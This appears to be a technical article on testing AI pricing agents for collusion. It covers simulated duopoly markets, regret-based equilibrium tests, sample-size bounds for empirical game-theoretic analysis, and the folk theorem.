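# Testing AI Pricing Agents for Collusion with Simulated Markets and Approximate Equilibria

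## Pricing agents, collusion and the idea of an equilibrium test

A pricing agent is a program that sets a seller's prices on its own. Hotels and airlines have used pricing software for decades, and online marketplaces have brought it to ordinary sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Newer agents learn a pricing strategy from experience or use a large language model to set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

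Competition authorities worry that AI pricing agents will keep prices high without anyone agreeing to it, and in experiments the agents often do. A price is supracompetitive if it is higher than the one sellers would set if each maximised its own profit in a single round. Economists use "collusion" only for supracompetitive prices that last because rivals answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Fish and colleagues use it more broadly, for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. Collusion in the narrower sense is harder to establish, because a high price may also come from a program that has failed to find its most profitable price.

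An equilibrium test is meant to separate these cases by experiment. The tester puts the agents into a simulated market, changes one agent's behaviour while the others keep theirs, and compares that agent's profits before and after. If no such change brings a noticeable gain, the agents are at or near an equilibrium. Statistics and computing power largely determine whether simulated runs can show if an agent would profit from undercutting its rivals. Whether the result would reveal collusion depends on what happens after the undercutting, which a small worked market makes easier to see.

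### The standard test market

Most of the experiments share one market, which *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes as the standard benchmark in this literature. Two sellers offer one product each and set their prices at the same moment. Buyers then choose between the two products and buying nothing. Seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 · exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

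units, and its profit is

π₁ = (p₁ − c) · q₁.

The formulas for seller 2 are the same with the labels exchanged. Economists call this form of demand logit demand.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, and a is the quality of each product, which Calvano and colleagues set at 2. The cost of making one more unit, c, is 1. The appeal of buying nothing, called the "outside good", is a₀, which is 0. The differentiation parameter μ, set at 0.25, controls how different the products seem to buyers. As μ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes, and a seller with even a slightly lower price gets nearly all the sales. The factor of 100 only changes the units. Fish and colleagues added it because they thought a figure such as 80.4 units sold was more natural to show a language model than 0.804.

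Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the one-round equilibrium price, each seller's price is the best reply to the other's, so neither can earn more by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both products would charge. In the scaled market of *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), the equilibrium price is 1.473, with a profit of 22.30 per seller, and the monopoly price is 1.925, with a profit of 33.75. About 6 per cent of buyers choose neither product at the equilibrium price, compared with 27 per cent at the monopoly price.

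Researchers usually report results as a position between the two profits. Calvano and colleagues called this measure the average profit gain, and Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, call it the Collusion Index:

Collusion Index = (average profit per seller − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30).

Sellers who earn 30 each therefore score 0.67. Despite its name, the index measures only profits, not how the sellers earned them. It is also a poor guide to what buyers pay once prices pass the monopoly level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that the index turns negative both when prices fall below the one-round equilibrium and when they rise so far that buyers leave the market. In the duopoly, two sellers who both charge about 2.35 earn roughly 22.30 each and score zero, although their buyers pay 60 per cent more than under competition.

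### Regret in a two-price market

Suppose each seller can charge only one of the two benchmark prices. The demand formula then gives both sellers' profits for each pair of prices. Each cell lists seller 1's profit first, then seller 2's.

| | Seller 2 charges 1.473 | Seller 2 charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1.473 | 22.30, 22.30 | 36.80, 11.80 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.925 | 11.80, 36.80 | 33.75, 33.75 |

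A strategy profile is a list that names one strategy for each seller, so this table has four profiles. A deviation is a change of strategy by one seller while the other keeps its own. A seller's regret is the most it could gain by a deviation, and Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, write it for player i as

regretᵢ(s) = max over sᵢ′ of uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s),

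where s is the profile, uᵢ is player i's payoff, sᵢ′ runs over the strategies open to player i, and s₋ᵢ stands for what everyone else does. The profile is an ε-equilibrium if nobody's regret exceeds ε. With ε = 0 it is a Nash equilibrium.

When both sellers charge 1.473, a seller that moves up to 1.925 drops from 22.30 to 11.80. Regret is zero and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. When both charge 1.925, a seller that undercuts goes from 33.75 to 36.80, so its regret is 3.05. In the lopsided cells the undercut seller would gain 10.50 by coming down. (The Collusion Index there is 0.17, an average that hides one seller doing very well at the other's expense.)

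The tester needs to choose the tolerance ε carefully. If it is 4, the monopoly pair passes as an approximate equilibrium of this table, even though a seller could earn more by undercutting. The list of permitted prices matters just as much. If a seller facing a rival at 1.925 may choose any price, its best choice is about 1.66, which earns 41.17. Its regret then rises from 3.05 to 7.42, although the prices the two sellers actually charge are the same.

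### One round or many

The competition described so far lasts one round, but real sellers compete repeatedly and can see each other's past prices. In the repeated game, a strategy is a rule that sets the next price based on past prices, and a seller who undercuts must consider how the other will respond.

Under grim trigger, a simple rule of this kind, a seller charges 1.925 as long as both sellers have done so, and 1.473 forever after either one departs from it. Economists compare profits over time using a discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit a round later. With δ = 0.95, the baseline of Calvano and colleagues, a seller that sticks to the high price earns 33.75 a round, worth 33.75 / 0.05 = 675 in total. A seller that undercuts to 1.66 earns 41.17 once and then at most 22.30 a round against a rival charging 1.473, worth only about 465 in total. Undercutting stops being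 attractive once δ exceeds 7.42 / 18.87, or 0.39, which agrees with the threshold of about 40 per cent that Calvano and colleagues report.

The same pair of high prices therefore fails an equilibrium test of the one-round game but passes a test of the repeated game. Grim trigger is only one of the strategies that can sustain high prices. The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, shows that a repeated game among patient players has a great many equilibria, and similar threats can sustain prices between the two benchmarks.

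In the one-round game, the only exact equilibrium is competitive pricing, so a pass is evidence of competitive pricing. In the repeated game, sellers can pass with or without colluding, so the tester also has to look at the price. Two sellers who always charge 1.473 are in equilibrium there too, and they aren't colluding. But if the price is 1.925 and no deviation is profitable, the rival's later behaviour must be taking away the 7.42 that a seller could gain by undercutting, and in this market the rival can do that only by charging less. Economists call this collusion. A high price together with a pass in the repeated game is therefore strong evidence of collusion, provided that the test tried undercutting and that ε was smaller than the gain from it.

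A high price combined with a failed equilibrium test suggests instead that the program could earn more by changing its strategy. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learning programs (simple trial-and-error learners) choose how much to produce. The programs held output below the equilibrium level, which raises prices, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. Yet output fell even further when the programs had no memory of past actions and no concern for the future. Such programs cannot punish rivals, so a failure to learn the best strategy seems a better explanation. Calvano and colleagues add that firms would quickly drop software that optimises so badly, which would make it a minor matter for antitrust. This is plausible, but it assumes that firms notice the problem, and buyers pay the high price until they do.

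### From formulas to simulation

Every number so far came from arithmetic, which was possible because the strategies were single prices or a one-line rule. Arithmetic is not enough when the strategy is a learning program whose prices depend on hundreds of thousands of earlier rounds and on its own random experiments. Calvano and colleagues judged analytical results for such systems to be out of reach, and a language model is no easier to write down as an equation. A tester can instead run the agents and record their profits.

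Empirical game-theoretic analysis, or EGTA, turns such records into a game. The analyst chooses a manageable set of strategies and runs combinations of them in a simulator. Each run of one strategy profile, called a simulator query, returns a noisy profit for each seller. Averaging repeated queries of the same profile fills one cell of a payoff table like the one above, and this table is called the empirical game. The analyst finds equilibria in the table, then tries to find a new strategy that would do better against them. If there is one, the analyst adds it to the set and repeats the process.

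Wellman and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, of the value the next item would add to its holdings. Because the bidders are interchangeable, only ten of the 27 possible profiles are distinct. In 10,000 simulations, a bidder earned 51.5 on average when all three used 0.3. A lone bidder who switched to 0.5 earned 44.2, and one who switched to 0.7 earned 28.9, so all three using 0.3 is an equilibrium of the estimated game. They also simulated a fourth fraction, 0.4. A bidder using it against two rivals at 0.3 earned 50.48, which is still less than 51.5, so the equilibrium holds when 0.4 is added as an option.

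The method grew out of research on automated trading. William Walsh's 2001 dissertation used simulation to estimate a game between bidding strategies in auctions that assemble a supply chain, and Walsh and a group at IBM soon applied the idea to pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents. Wellman (2006), in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, presented it as a way to link game theory and simulation. Much of its development came through the Trading Agent Competition, a series of tournaments in which research teams entered programs to trade in invented markets. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, by Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, observes that a tournament yields results from just one path through the possible combinations of entrants. EGTA let researchers examine combinations that the tournaments had not played. One early study used it to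 understand why the 2003 supply-chain tournament was prone to ruinous price cutting, the opposite of collusion. Each sample of that game took seven hours of processor time, so the computing time needed for queries has been an issue from the start.

Luo and colleagues have since applied EGTA directly to pricing agents.

### What a test has to fix

Before any run begins, the tester has to decide whether to test for equilibrium in the one-round game or the repeated game. The same prices can be an equilibrium in one but not the other, so a report that the agents "are in equilibrium" is nearly meaningless unless the tester specifies the game.

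The tester also has to choose which deviations to consider. Checking one profile takes much less work than mapping the whole game, because it requires only that profile and the ones that a single seller can reach from it. If each seller has 15 permitted prices, the one-round duopoly has 225 profiles, but checking one of them requires only 29. In the repeated game, an agent that remembers only the last round can face 225 situations and choose among 15 prices in each, which gives 15²²⁵ possible strategies, a number with 265 digits. The tester cannot try them all, and must either calculate the best reply in some other way or test only a selection. Adding deviations to the selection can raise the measured regret but never lower it, so one profitable deviation is enough to fail a profile (once enough runs have ruled out noise), while a pass applies only to the alternatives tested.

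A simulation model is still a model, as Wellman and colleagues remark, and in pricing the test's verdict can depend on the model's details. *Who Leads and Who Collects* puts the one-round equilibrium price at 1.33 and the monopoly price at 2.05 when there are four sellers instead of two and everything else is the same. A price of 1.40 is then supracompetitive, whereas in the duopoly it is below the competitive level. A tester whose simulator left out two of the four sellers would therefore misjudge that price, and averaging over more queries would not correct the error.

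## Counting simulator queries: the algorithms of Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald

A formula gave every profit exactly in the two-price market, but each cell of an empirical game is an average of noisy runs and may be inaccurate. An error in one cell can hide a profitable deviation or make one appear where none exists. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, worked out how many runs are needed to keep such errors small. Amy Greenwald of Brown University co-wrote that paper and two follow-ups from 2022, one of which corrects a mistake in the earlier work.

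Their approach comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a branch of machine-learning theory. A PAC guarantee has two numbers, an error ε and a failure probability δ. With δ = 0.05, the procedure's estimate is off by more than ε in at most 5 per cent of its uses. The "true" profit of a profile is the average that the simulator would return over infinitely many runs. The guarantee does not cover whether that average matches a real market or which strategies are chosen for simulation.

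### Why accurate profits give approximate equilibria

Suppose that every estimated profit lies within ε of the true one. Write u for a seller's true profit and û for the estimate. Take a profile s that is a γ-equilibrium of the empirical game, so that no seller appears to gain more than γ by deviating. If one seller deviates and s′ is the resulting profile, its true gain is

u(s′) − u(s) ≤ (û(s′) + ε) − (û(s) − ε) = û(s′) − û(s) + 2ε ≤ γ + 2ε.

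So s is a (γ + 2ε)-equilibrium of the simulated game. The error counts twice because, in the worst case, the estimate is too low for the deviation and too high for the original profile. The same steps work with u and û exchanged, so a true equilibrium, which has zero regret, has a measured regret of at most 2ε.

A tester who lists all the 2ε-equilibria of the empirical game will therefore miss no true equilibrium, and everything on the list is at worst a 4ε-equilibrium of the simulated game. The result also covers mixed strategies, in which a seller picks among its strategies at random. Expected profit is then a weighted average of cells in the table, and the error of a weighted average cannot exceed the largest error in the table. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, later extended the result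 to any quantity that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest profit error. The multiple is two for regret and one for some measures of the players' total welfare.

The two-price table shows that the factor of two is necessary. When both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925, each earns 33.75 and could earn 36.80 by undercutting, a regret of 3.05. If the simulator's average is 1.525 too high for the monopoly pair and 1.525 too low for undercutting, both averages are 35.275, the measured regret is zero, and the monopoly pair passes as an exact equilibrium. If the errors were at most 0.5, the measured regret would lie between 2.05 and 4.05, and the pair would fail at any tolerance below 2.05.

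Besides regret, a competition authority might want to know how much sellers could earn at the most profitable equilibrium. Accurate profit estimates do not guarantee an accurate answer, because small errors can add or remove equilibria and so change it sharply. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues make the equivalent point about the worst equilibrium for the players. In the example, the only true equilibrium of the one-round game pays each seller 22.30, but the mistaken table has a second one that pays each 35.275.

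### How many runs the profits need

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far an average of independent runs is likely to stray. If a tester averages one profit over m runs, the chance of an error above ε is at most

2 · exp(−2mε²/c²),

where c is the range of the profit, the difference between the highest and lowest values that a single run can return. An empirical game contains many profits, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues handle this by adding up the failure probabilities. If there are |I| profits to estimate and each fails with a probability of at most δ/|I|, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. Setting the expression above equal to δ/|I| and solving for ε gives

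ε = c · √( ln(2|I|/δ) / (2m) ).

The number of profits, |I|, is the number of profiles times the number of sellers, and ln is the natural logarithm. Solving the formula for the number of runs per profile gives m = c² · ln(2|I|/δ) / (2ε²).

With two sellers and ten strategies each, there are 100 profiles. Each run of a profile returns two profits, so |I| = 200. Confidence of 95 per cent means δ = 0.05, and an error of 1 per cent of the profit range means ε/c = 0.01. The logarithm is ln(8,000) = 8.987, and dividing it by 2 × 0.0001 gives 44,936. The tester needs about 45,000 runs of each profile, or 4.5 million in all, and can then trust any measured regret to within 2 per cent of the profit range.

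The number of runs depends mostly on the precision required. Halving ε multiplies the runs by four. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent only increases the runs per profile from 45,000 to 53,000, and giving each seller twenty strategies increases them to 52,000, though there are then 400 profiles to run. The correction for many estimates is worth the extra runs. Without it, the tester would stop at about 18,400 runs per profile, and the guarantee would allow an average of ten profits out of 200 to be off by more than 1 per cent.

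Adding up failure probabilities is valid whether or not the errors are related. An earlier bound by Karl Tuyls and colleagues was slightly tighter but assumed that players' payoffs are independent, which is unlikely in a market where a burst of demand can raise every seller's profit at once. Because the errors can be related, the tester can also reuse the same simulated buyers for every profile. Cousins and colleagues therefore count draws of random market conditions separately from simulator queries. In the example, 45,000 draws are enough for all 4.5 million queries. The difference matters if each draw comes from costly market research and the simulator takes little compute to run.

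Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the profits, so it has to allow for the noisiest case, in which every run lands at one extreme or the other. Most simulators are calmer than that. Bennett's inequality takes the variance v into account and bounds the error by

c · ln(2|I|/δ) / (3m) + √( 2v · ln(2|I|/δ) / m ).

The left-hand term shrinks in proportion to 1/m as runs accumulate. The term under the root shrinks more slowly but is small when the variance is small. If the standard deviation of a single run is a tenth of the profit range, about 2,400 runs per profile are enough, instead of 45,000. But the tester rarely knows the variance in advance. Cousins and colleagues derived a version that uses the variance measured in the runs, with a larger allowance because that variance is an estimate. With the same standard deviation, this version needs about 4,900 runs. Even if every run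 returned the same profit, it would need about 1,900, because a rare extreme outcome might not have appeared yet.

Another alternative is the Rademacher average, which measures how closely the profits in a particular table can fit random noise. The analyst multiplies each run's profits by +1 or −1 at random, averages each profit in the table across runs, and takes the largest average in absolute value. This measure has no explicit penalty for the number of profits, and it is small when profits rise and fall together. But the bound based on it has a larger constant. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues calculate that it can be tighter than Hoeffding's bound only when |I|, the number of profits, exceeds 1/(2δ⁸). At 95 per cent confidence that is 12.8 billion profits, or two sellers with 80,000 strategies each. The bound is therefore of little use for tables of the size that anyone would fill by simulating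 pricing agents.

### Global sampling and progressive sampling

Areyan Viqueira and colleagues turned these bounds into two algorithms. In the simpler one, global sampling, the tester fixes m, runs every profile m times, fills the table with the averages and calculates ε from the formula. The algorithm did better than its guarantee in experiments on 400 small random games with three players, where they reduced the reported ε to see when the guarantee about equilibria would fail. It still held at the stated rate at five-eighths of the reported error, and at half the error it began to fail only for the stricter confidence levels. Since the number of runs grows with the inverse square of ε, a tester could often use well under half the number in the formula, but would then have no proof that the error is within ε.

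Progressive sampling with pruning tries to avoid spending runs on profiles that do not need them. It proceeds in rounds:

1. Run every remaining profile a modest number of times and compute the current error bound, ε̂.
2. Stop sampling the profits that no longer matter.
3. Double the number of runs and repeat, until ε̂ falls to the target ε or the budget is gone.

Any round can fail, so the algorithm must divide the total allowed failure probability, δ, among the rounds. With five rounds and δ = 0.05, an equal split allows each round a failure probability of 0.01.

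The 2019 rule for step 2 uses regret. If a seller's measured regret at some profile exceeds 2ε̂, its true regret there must be above zero, so the profile cannot be an equilibrium and the algorithm stops refining its estimate of that seller's profit there. Mixed equilibria need a more cautious rule, because a strategy that does badly in one profile may still belong in a mixture. For these, the algorithm drops a strategy only if another clearly beats it whatever the rivals do. Given the same total number of samples, pruning gave tighter results than global sampling in games with 324 or 1,024 profits to estimate, but slightly worse results in games with 8 or 24. The duopoly with ten strategies per seller has 200 profits to estimate, which puts it between these two groups.

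Cousins and colleagues kept the rounds but changed the stopping rule. Their version stops estimating a profit once its error bound reaches the target, regardless of regret, so noisier profiles get more runs. This might suit pricing agents, since two programs that always settle on the same price need far fewer runs than two whose prices vary from run to run. In tests on random games, the savings were large when most profits had a variance far below the maximum, and small when most were close to it. The method used fewer queries than global sampling even when global sampling was given the largest variance in advance, but it needed more draws of random conditions.

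Cousins and colleagues also showed that any method that estimates the whole table to within ε needs a number of queries proportional to the sum of the variances divided by ε², times a logarithm. Their method comes close to that minimum, so a tester who wants to use substantially fewer queries has to learn less than the whole table.

### The pruning mistake and its repair

Pruning by regret does learn less, and its published guarantee was wrong. Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, examined a 2020 version of the algorithm, which was supposed to guarantee that every 2ε-equilibrium of the final table is a 4ε-equilibrium of the simulated game. The 2019 paper has the same rule and states the same guarantee. Their counterexample needs only one player with a real choice. The true payoffs are 2 for strategy a₁ and 1 for strategy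 a₂, so the regret of playing a₂ is 1. The target error is 0.2.

Suppose the early estimates are 2.45 and 1.45, with an error bound of 0.45 (one choice of figures that fits the example). The measured regret of a₂ is 1.0, more than twice the error bound, so the algorithm correctly concludes that a₂ is not an equilibrium and stops sampling it. It continues sampling a₁ until the estimate is 1.8 with an error bound of 0.2, which meets the target. The final table shows 1.8 for a₁ and the old figure of 1.45 for a₂, so the measured regret of a₂ is 0.35. That is below 2ε = 0.4, so a₂ counts as an approximate equilibrium, although its true regret of 1 is well above 4ε = 0.8. Every estimate stayed within its stated error throughout, so bad luck does not explain the result.

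The algorithm correctly discarded a₂ but left an outdated, overly favorable estimate of it in the table. The original proof had assumed that discarded profiles no longer mattered. Mishra and colleagues showed that a weaker guarantee still holds, in which an exact equilibrium of the final table, with a measured regret of zero, is a 2ε-equilibrium of the simulated game. That is not enough for a collusion test, which allows a tolerance because noisy agents seldom play an exact equilibrium.

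The repaired rule, PS-REG, waits longer before discarding a profit. The analyst sets γ*, the largest measured regret at which a profile may still count as an approximate equilibrium. PS-REG discards a profit only when its measured regret exceeds both 2ε̂ and γ* + ε + ε̂. The true profit of the best alternative to the discarded strategy may be ε̂ below its early estimate, and its final estimate may be a further ε below its true profit. Even then, the measured regret stays above γ*, so the discarded profile cannot later count as an approximate equilibrium. In the counterexample, with γ* set at 2ε = 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.45 = 1.05. The measured regret is only 1.0, so the algorithm keeps sampling a₂.

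Two refinements, PS-REG+ and PS-REG-M, give each profit its own error bound instead of applying the largest one to all. PS-REG+ covers equilibria in which each player uses a single strategy. PS-REG-M also covers mixed equilibria, with the slightly weaker guarantee that a mixed γ-equilibrium of the table is a (2ε + 3γ/2)-equilibrium of the simulated game.

Mishra and colleagues tested the rules on random two-player games with 40 strategies per player. At the smallest error targets, PS-REG+ needed over 50 per cent fewer queries than Cousins and colleagues' method, and PS-REG-M needed over 40 per cent fewer. The individual error bounds were essential. Regret pruning with a single bound for the whole table used more queries than the older method did without regret pruning. Even with half the queries, the worked example would still need millions of runs.

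### Checking one profile

A tester with particular pricing agents in hand often wants to know only whether either seller could gain by leaving the profile that the agents already play. In a ten-by-ten table, that profile and the ones a single seller can reach from it form one row and one column, which share a cell, so there are 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 profiles. Only the deviating seller's profit matters in each deviation. That leaves ten profits for each seller, 20 in all instead of 200, and Hoeffding's formula gives

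m = ln(2 · 20 / 0.05) / (2 · 0.01²) = 6.685 / 0.0002 ≈ 33,400.

Repeating the calculation for other cases, with confidence fixed at 95 per cent and error at 1 per cent of the range, shows what reduces the number of queries.

| Two sellers | Profiles | Profits to estimate | Runs per profile | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strategies each, whole game | 100 | 200 | 44,900 | 4.5 million |
| Ten strategies each, one profile | 19 | 20 | 33,400 | 635,000 |
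| Twenty strategies each, whole game | 400 | 800 | 51,900 | 20.7 million |
| Twenty strategies each, one profile | 39 | 40 | 36,900 | 1.4 million |

Checking one profile of the smaller game takes about a seventh as many simulator queries as estimating the whole game. Most of the reduction comes from running fewer profiles, and only a little from the smaller logarithm. The advantage grows quickly with the number of sellers. With four sellers and ten strategies each, there are 10,000 profiles, and checking one requires running only 37 of them.

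Checking a single profile takes fewer simulator queries than estimating the whole game, but it also gives a narrower answer. A whole-game estimate lets the tester search for every equilibrium, including collusive ones that the agents have not reached but might. A single-profile check gives no information about other profiles, so it is suitable for judging agents as they behave now but not for determining whether a market could support collusion at all.

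The true regret lies within 2ε of the measured regret, so the profile passes if the measured regret plus 2ε is below the tolerance and fails if the measured regret minus 2ε is above it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more runs. The number of runs needed depends on how much a seller can gain by deviating. For example, assume that one run of the standard duopoly could return any profit from 0 to 50, and that both sellers charge the monopoly price in the one-round game. If the only other price on the list is 1.473, the best deviation gains 3.05, and about 14,400 runs per profile guarantee that the test will detect it. If the list includes a price near 1.66, the gain is 7.42 and about 2,400 runs are enough. Including a more profitable deviation therefore makes the test stricter and reduces the number of runs it needs.

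These run counts are large when each run is slow. Each game of the old supply-chain tournament took seven hours of processor time. At that rate, 635,000 runs would take one processor about 500 years, and 4.5 million would take about 3,600 years.

The smaller number of queries also suffices only if the tester chooses the profile before looking at the runs. If the tester first searches a noisy table for a promising profile and then certifies it from the same data, the search tends to favour profiles whose errors make them look better than they are. The correction must then cover every profile that could have been chosen, which brings back the larger logarithm. Using fresh runs for the chosen profile avoids the problem.

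### Certificates for the profile that a search returns

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) address this situation in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*. The players in their games are a network's attacker and defender, but the mathematics applies to any two-player game, including a duopoly. Their certificate covers only the profile that the search returns. It relies on an error bound that holds simultaneously at every stage of sampling, so the analyst can use earlier results to choose what to simulate next and can stop at any time.

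They also count the cells that a mixed profile requires. If the players have n₁ and n₂ strategies and mix over s₁ and s₂ of them, the number is

n₁s₂ + n₂s₁ − s₁s₂.

If each seller has ten strategies and neither mixes, this is again 19. If both mix over two strategies it is 36, and if both mix over all ten it is 100. Checking therefore takes few queries only when the equilibrium uses few strategies. In one of their test games, a military allocation game called Colonel Blotto, each player mixed over 12 of its 21 strategies, and the certificate required 82 per cent of the table.

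Sampling adaptively raises the number of runs required. For the ten-by-ten duopoly, their formula gives about 59,000 runs per profile instead of 45,000 when only the range of the noise is known. If the noise is known to behave like a bell curve with a standard deviation of a tenth of the range, the figure drops to about 2,300, or 44,000 in total for the 19 profiles. Lanier and colleagues write that covering a game takes few runs but estimating it precisely takes many. In a game with 30 strategies per player and that level of noise, four runs per cell leave the regret uncertain by about half the payoff range, and reducing the uncertainty to 5 per cent takes about 512 runs per cell.

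Their method simulates some cells and fills in the rest with predictions from a model trained on the simulated ones. Poor predictions can lead the search to a poor profile, but they cannot affect the returned profile's measured regret once all deviations from it have been simulated. If a deviation has not been simulated, the certificate is calculated as if that deviation earned the highest possible payoff. This keeps the certificate valid, but for an unmixed profile, one missing deviation usually makes it too loose to be useful.

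In the same paper, Lanier and colleagues ran global sampling, Cousins and colleagues' method and PS-REG-M on a budget that covered only 5 per cent of the table at each step. None of the three discarded any profiles. The published schedule for Cousins and colleagues' method starts at 294 runs per cell, but the budget covered only ten cell evaluations in total. On fixed tables of 21 by 21, PS-REG-M began to prune only when the budget reached 100 times the size of the table, and then dropped only 0.5 per cent of the profits in one game and 6.1 per cent in Colonel Blotto. These results do not contradict the savings from pruning that Mishra and colleagues measured at very fine error targets, but they mean that a tester with slow simulations should not count on such savings.

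All of these results treat a strategy as a single entry in a table, however many rounds of pricing it involves. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) covers games played in steps, where the players move at the same time and chance partly determines what happens next. The analyst learns a model of the game and solves that model. The guarantee is of a familiar kind, in that a true equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the learned model, with a tolerance that grows with the model's error. It concerns only the amount of data and assumes that some solver can find the model's equilibria.

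### Games whose rules are fully known

The tester has to sample only because they cannot see inside the game. In *When Are We Near Nash?*, Li and Huang (2026) study games such as small variants of poker, where the analyst knows every rule and every probability. Computing the exact regret of a profile then takes one backward pass through the game tree for each player. The result has no sampling noise, so it needs no δ or confidence level.

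Li and Huang avoid even that pass while a solver is running. Programs that search for equilibria already keep running totals of each player's regrets, and Li and Huang use these totals to compute an upper limit on how much any player could gain by deviating. They ran sixteen solvers on 64 variants of a small poker game and kept, for each variant, the profile with the lowest limit. In 57 of the 64, the chosen profile had a regret of at most 0.00001, and the limit was low enough to prove it each time. To measure regret by sampling to within a hundred-thousandth of the profit range, the tester in the duopoly would need about 134 billion runs for each of the 19 profiles.

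Most learning programs and language models can't be analysed this exactly, because nobody can write down their behaviour as a tree of moves and probabilities.

Equilibria can be hard to find even when the rules of the game are known. As Li and Huang note, computing one to high precision is PPAD-complete even with two players, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class that has no known fast general method. This hardly matters for the small tables in a test of pricing agents, because a computer solves them in milliseconds and nearly all the computing time goes to the simulator runs.

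## A pricing game with 101 known equilibria

Exact calculation is also possible for a small enough pricing game. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) shrank the standard duopoly until they could list every equilibrium of the repeated game, and found 101. Each would pass an equilibrium test at a suitable discount factor, but only one rules out lasting high prices altogether.

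### Three prices and one round of memory

The sellers in this game face the usual logit demand but can charge only the one-round equilibrium price of 1.473, the monopoly price of 1.925, or the midpoint, 1.699. The demand formula gives these profits for seller 1:

| | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.699 | Rival charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1.473 | 22.30 | 30.99 | 36.80 |
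| Seller 1 charges 1.699 | 18.54 | 30.39 | 41.00 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.925 | 11.80 | 21.97 | 33.75 |

In a single round, a seller does best by undercutting a rival who charges 1.699 or 1.925, so the one-round game has only one equilibrium, in which both sellers charge 1.473.

In the repeated game, each seller remembers the two prices from the previous round. There are nine such pairs, called states, and a strategy names a price for each state. That gives each seller 3⁹ = 19,683 strategies, and the two together about 387 million profiles. Eschenbaum and Meylahn count a profile if it is a Nash equilibrium at some discount factor δ, so the 101 do not all exist at the same δ. (Here δ again stands for the discount factor, not a failure probability.)

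The strategies are fixed rules, so each state leads to exactly one next state, and play must end in a single state or a repeating cycle. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call this end point an attractor. One strategy profile can have several attractors, so they classify each equilibrium by the one reached from the most starting states. By this measure, 28 equilibria are competitive, 48 are partly collusive, with both sellers at 1.699, and 25 are fully collusive, with both at 1.925. The partly collusive equilibria have a Collusion Index of about 0.7, although their price is only halfway between the competitive and fully collusive prices, because the first half of the price increase brings most of the extra profit.

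An average of these outcomes would describe none of them well. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, makes the same criticism of simulation studies that report only average prices and profits.

The competitive label is also misleading. In 27 of the 28 competitive equilibria, the sellers play a grim trigger strategy. If they start at a particular pair of high prices, they stay there, but any departure leads to 1.473 for good. Sellers who start almost anywhere else end up competing. In the remaining equilibrium, both sellers charge 1.473 whatever happened before.

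A tester who always starts the simulator at low prices would therefore see competitive prices and no profitable deviation in all 28. The stricter definition of equilibrium in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) does not solve this. It requires that no seller can gain by deviating from any starting state, and a grim trigger profile meets that condition if the sellers are patient enough. The tester has to start runs from many states and record the price at which each run settles.

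### Why repeated games have so many equilibria

The folk theorem explains where these equilibria come from. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the theorem in terms of a player's reservation value, which is the lowest profit the other players can hold that player to if it responds as well as it can. If players discount the future little enough, any feasible combination of average profits that gives every player more than its reservation value is a Nash equilibrium outcome of the infinitely repeated game.

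In the proof, everyone plays the actions that produce the desired profits until somebody deviates. From then on, the others hold the deviator to its reservation value. Deviating brings at most a limited, one-time gain, which for a patient player is smaller than the permanent loss that follows.

In the three-price game the reservation value is 22.30, because a rival hurts a seller most by charging 1.473. No fixed pair of unequal prices can last, since the seller with the higher price earns at most 21.97 and would do better at 1.473. Both sellers earn more than 22.30 if they both charge 1.699 or both charge 1.925, so the theorem covers both prices. It covers far more outcomes when sellers have a wider choice of prices. A rival that sells at its cost of 1 can hold a seller's profit to about 6.9, so even average profits below the competitive level are possible in equilibrium.

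That threat is hard to believe, because a seller that charges its own cost earns nothing. Game theorists therefore often require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which carrying out the punishment is in the punisher's interest. James Friedman had already shown that permanently reverting to the one-round equilibrium meets this requirement and can sustain any outcome that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, with two players, subgame perfect equilibria can sustain the full range of outcomes in the folk theorem. In their construction, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to their original actions.

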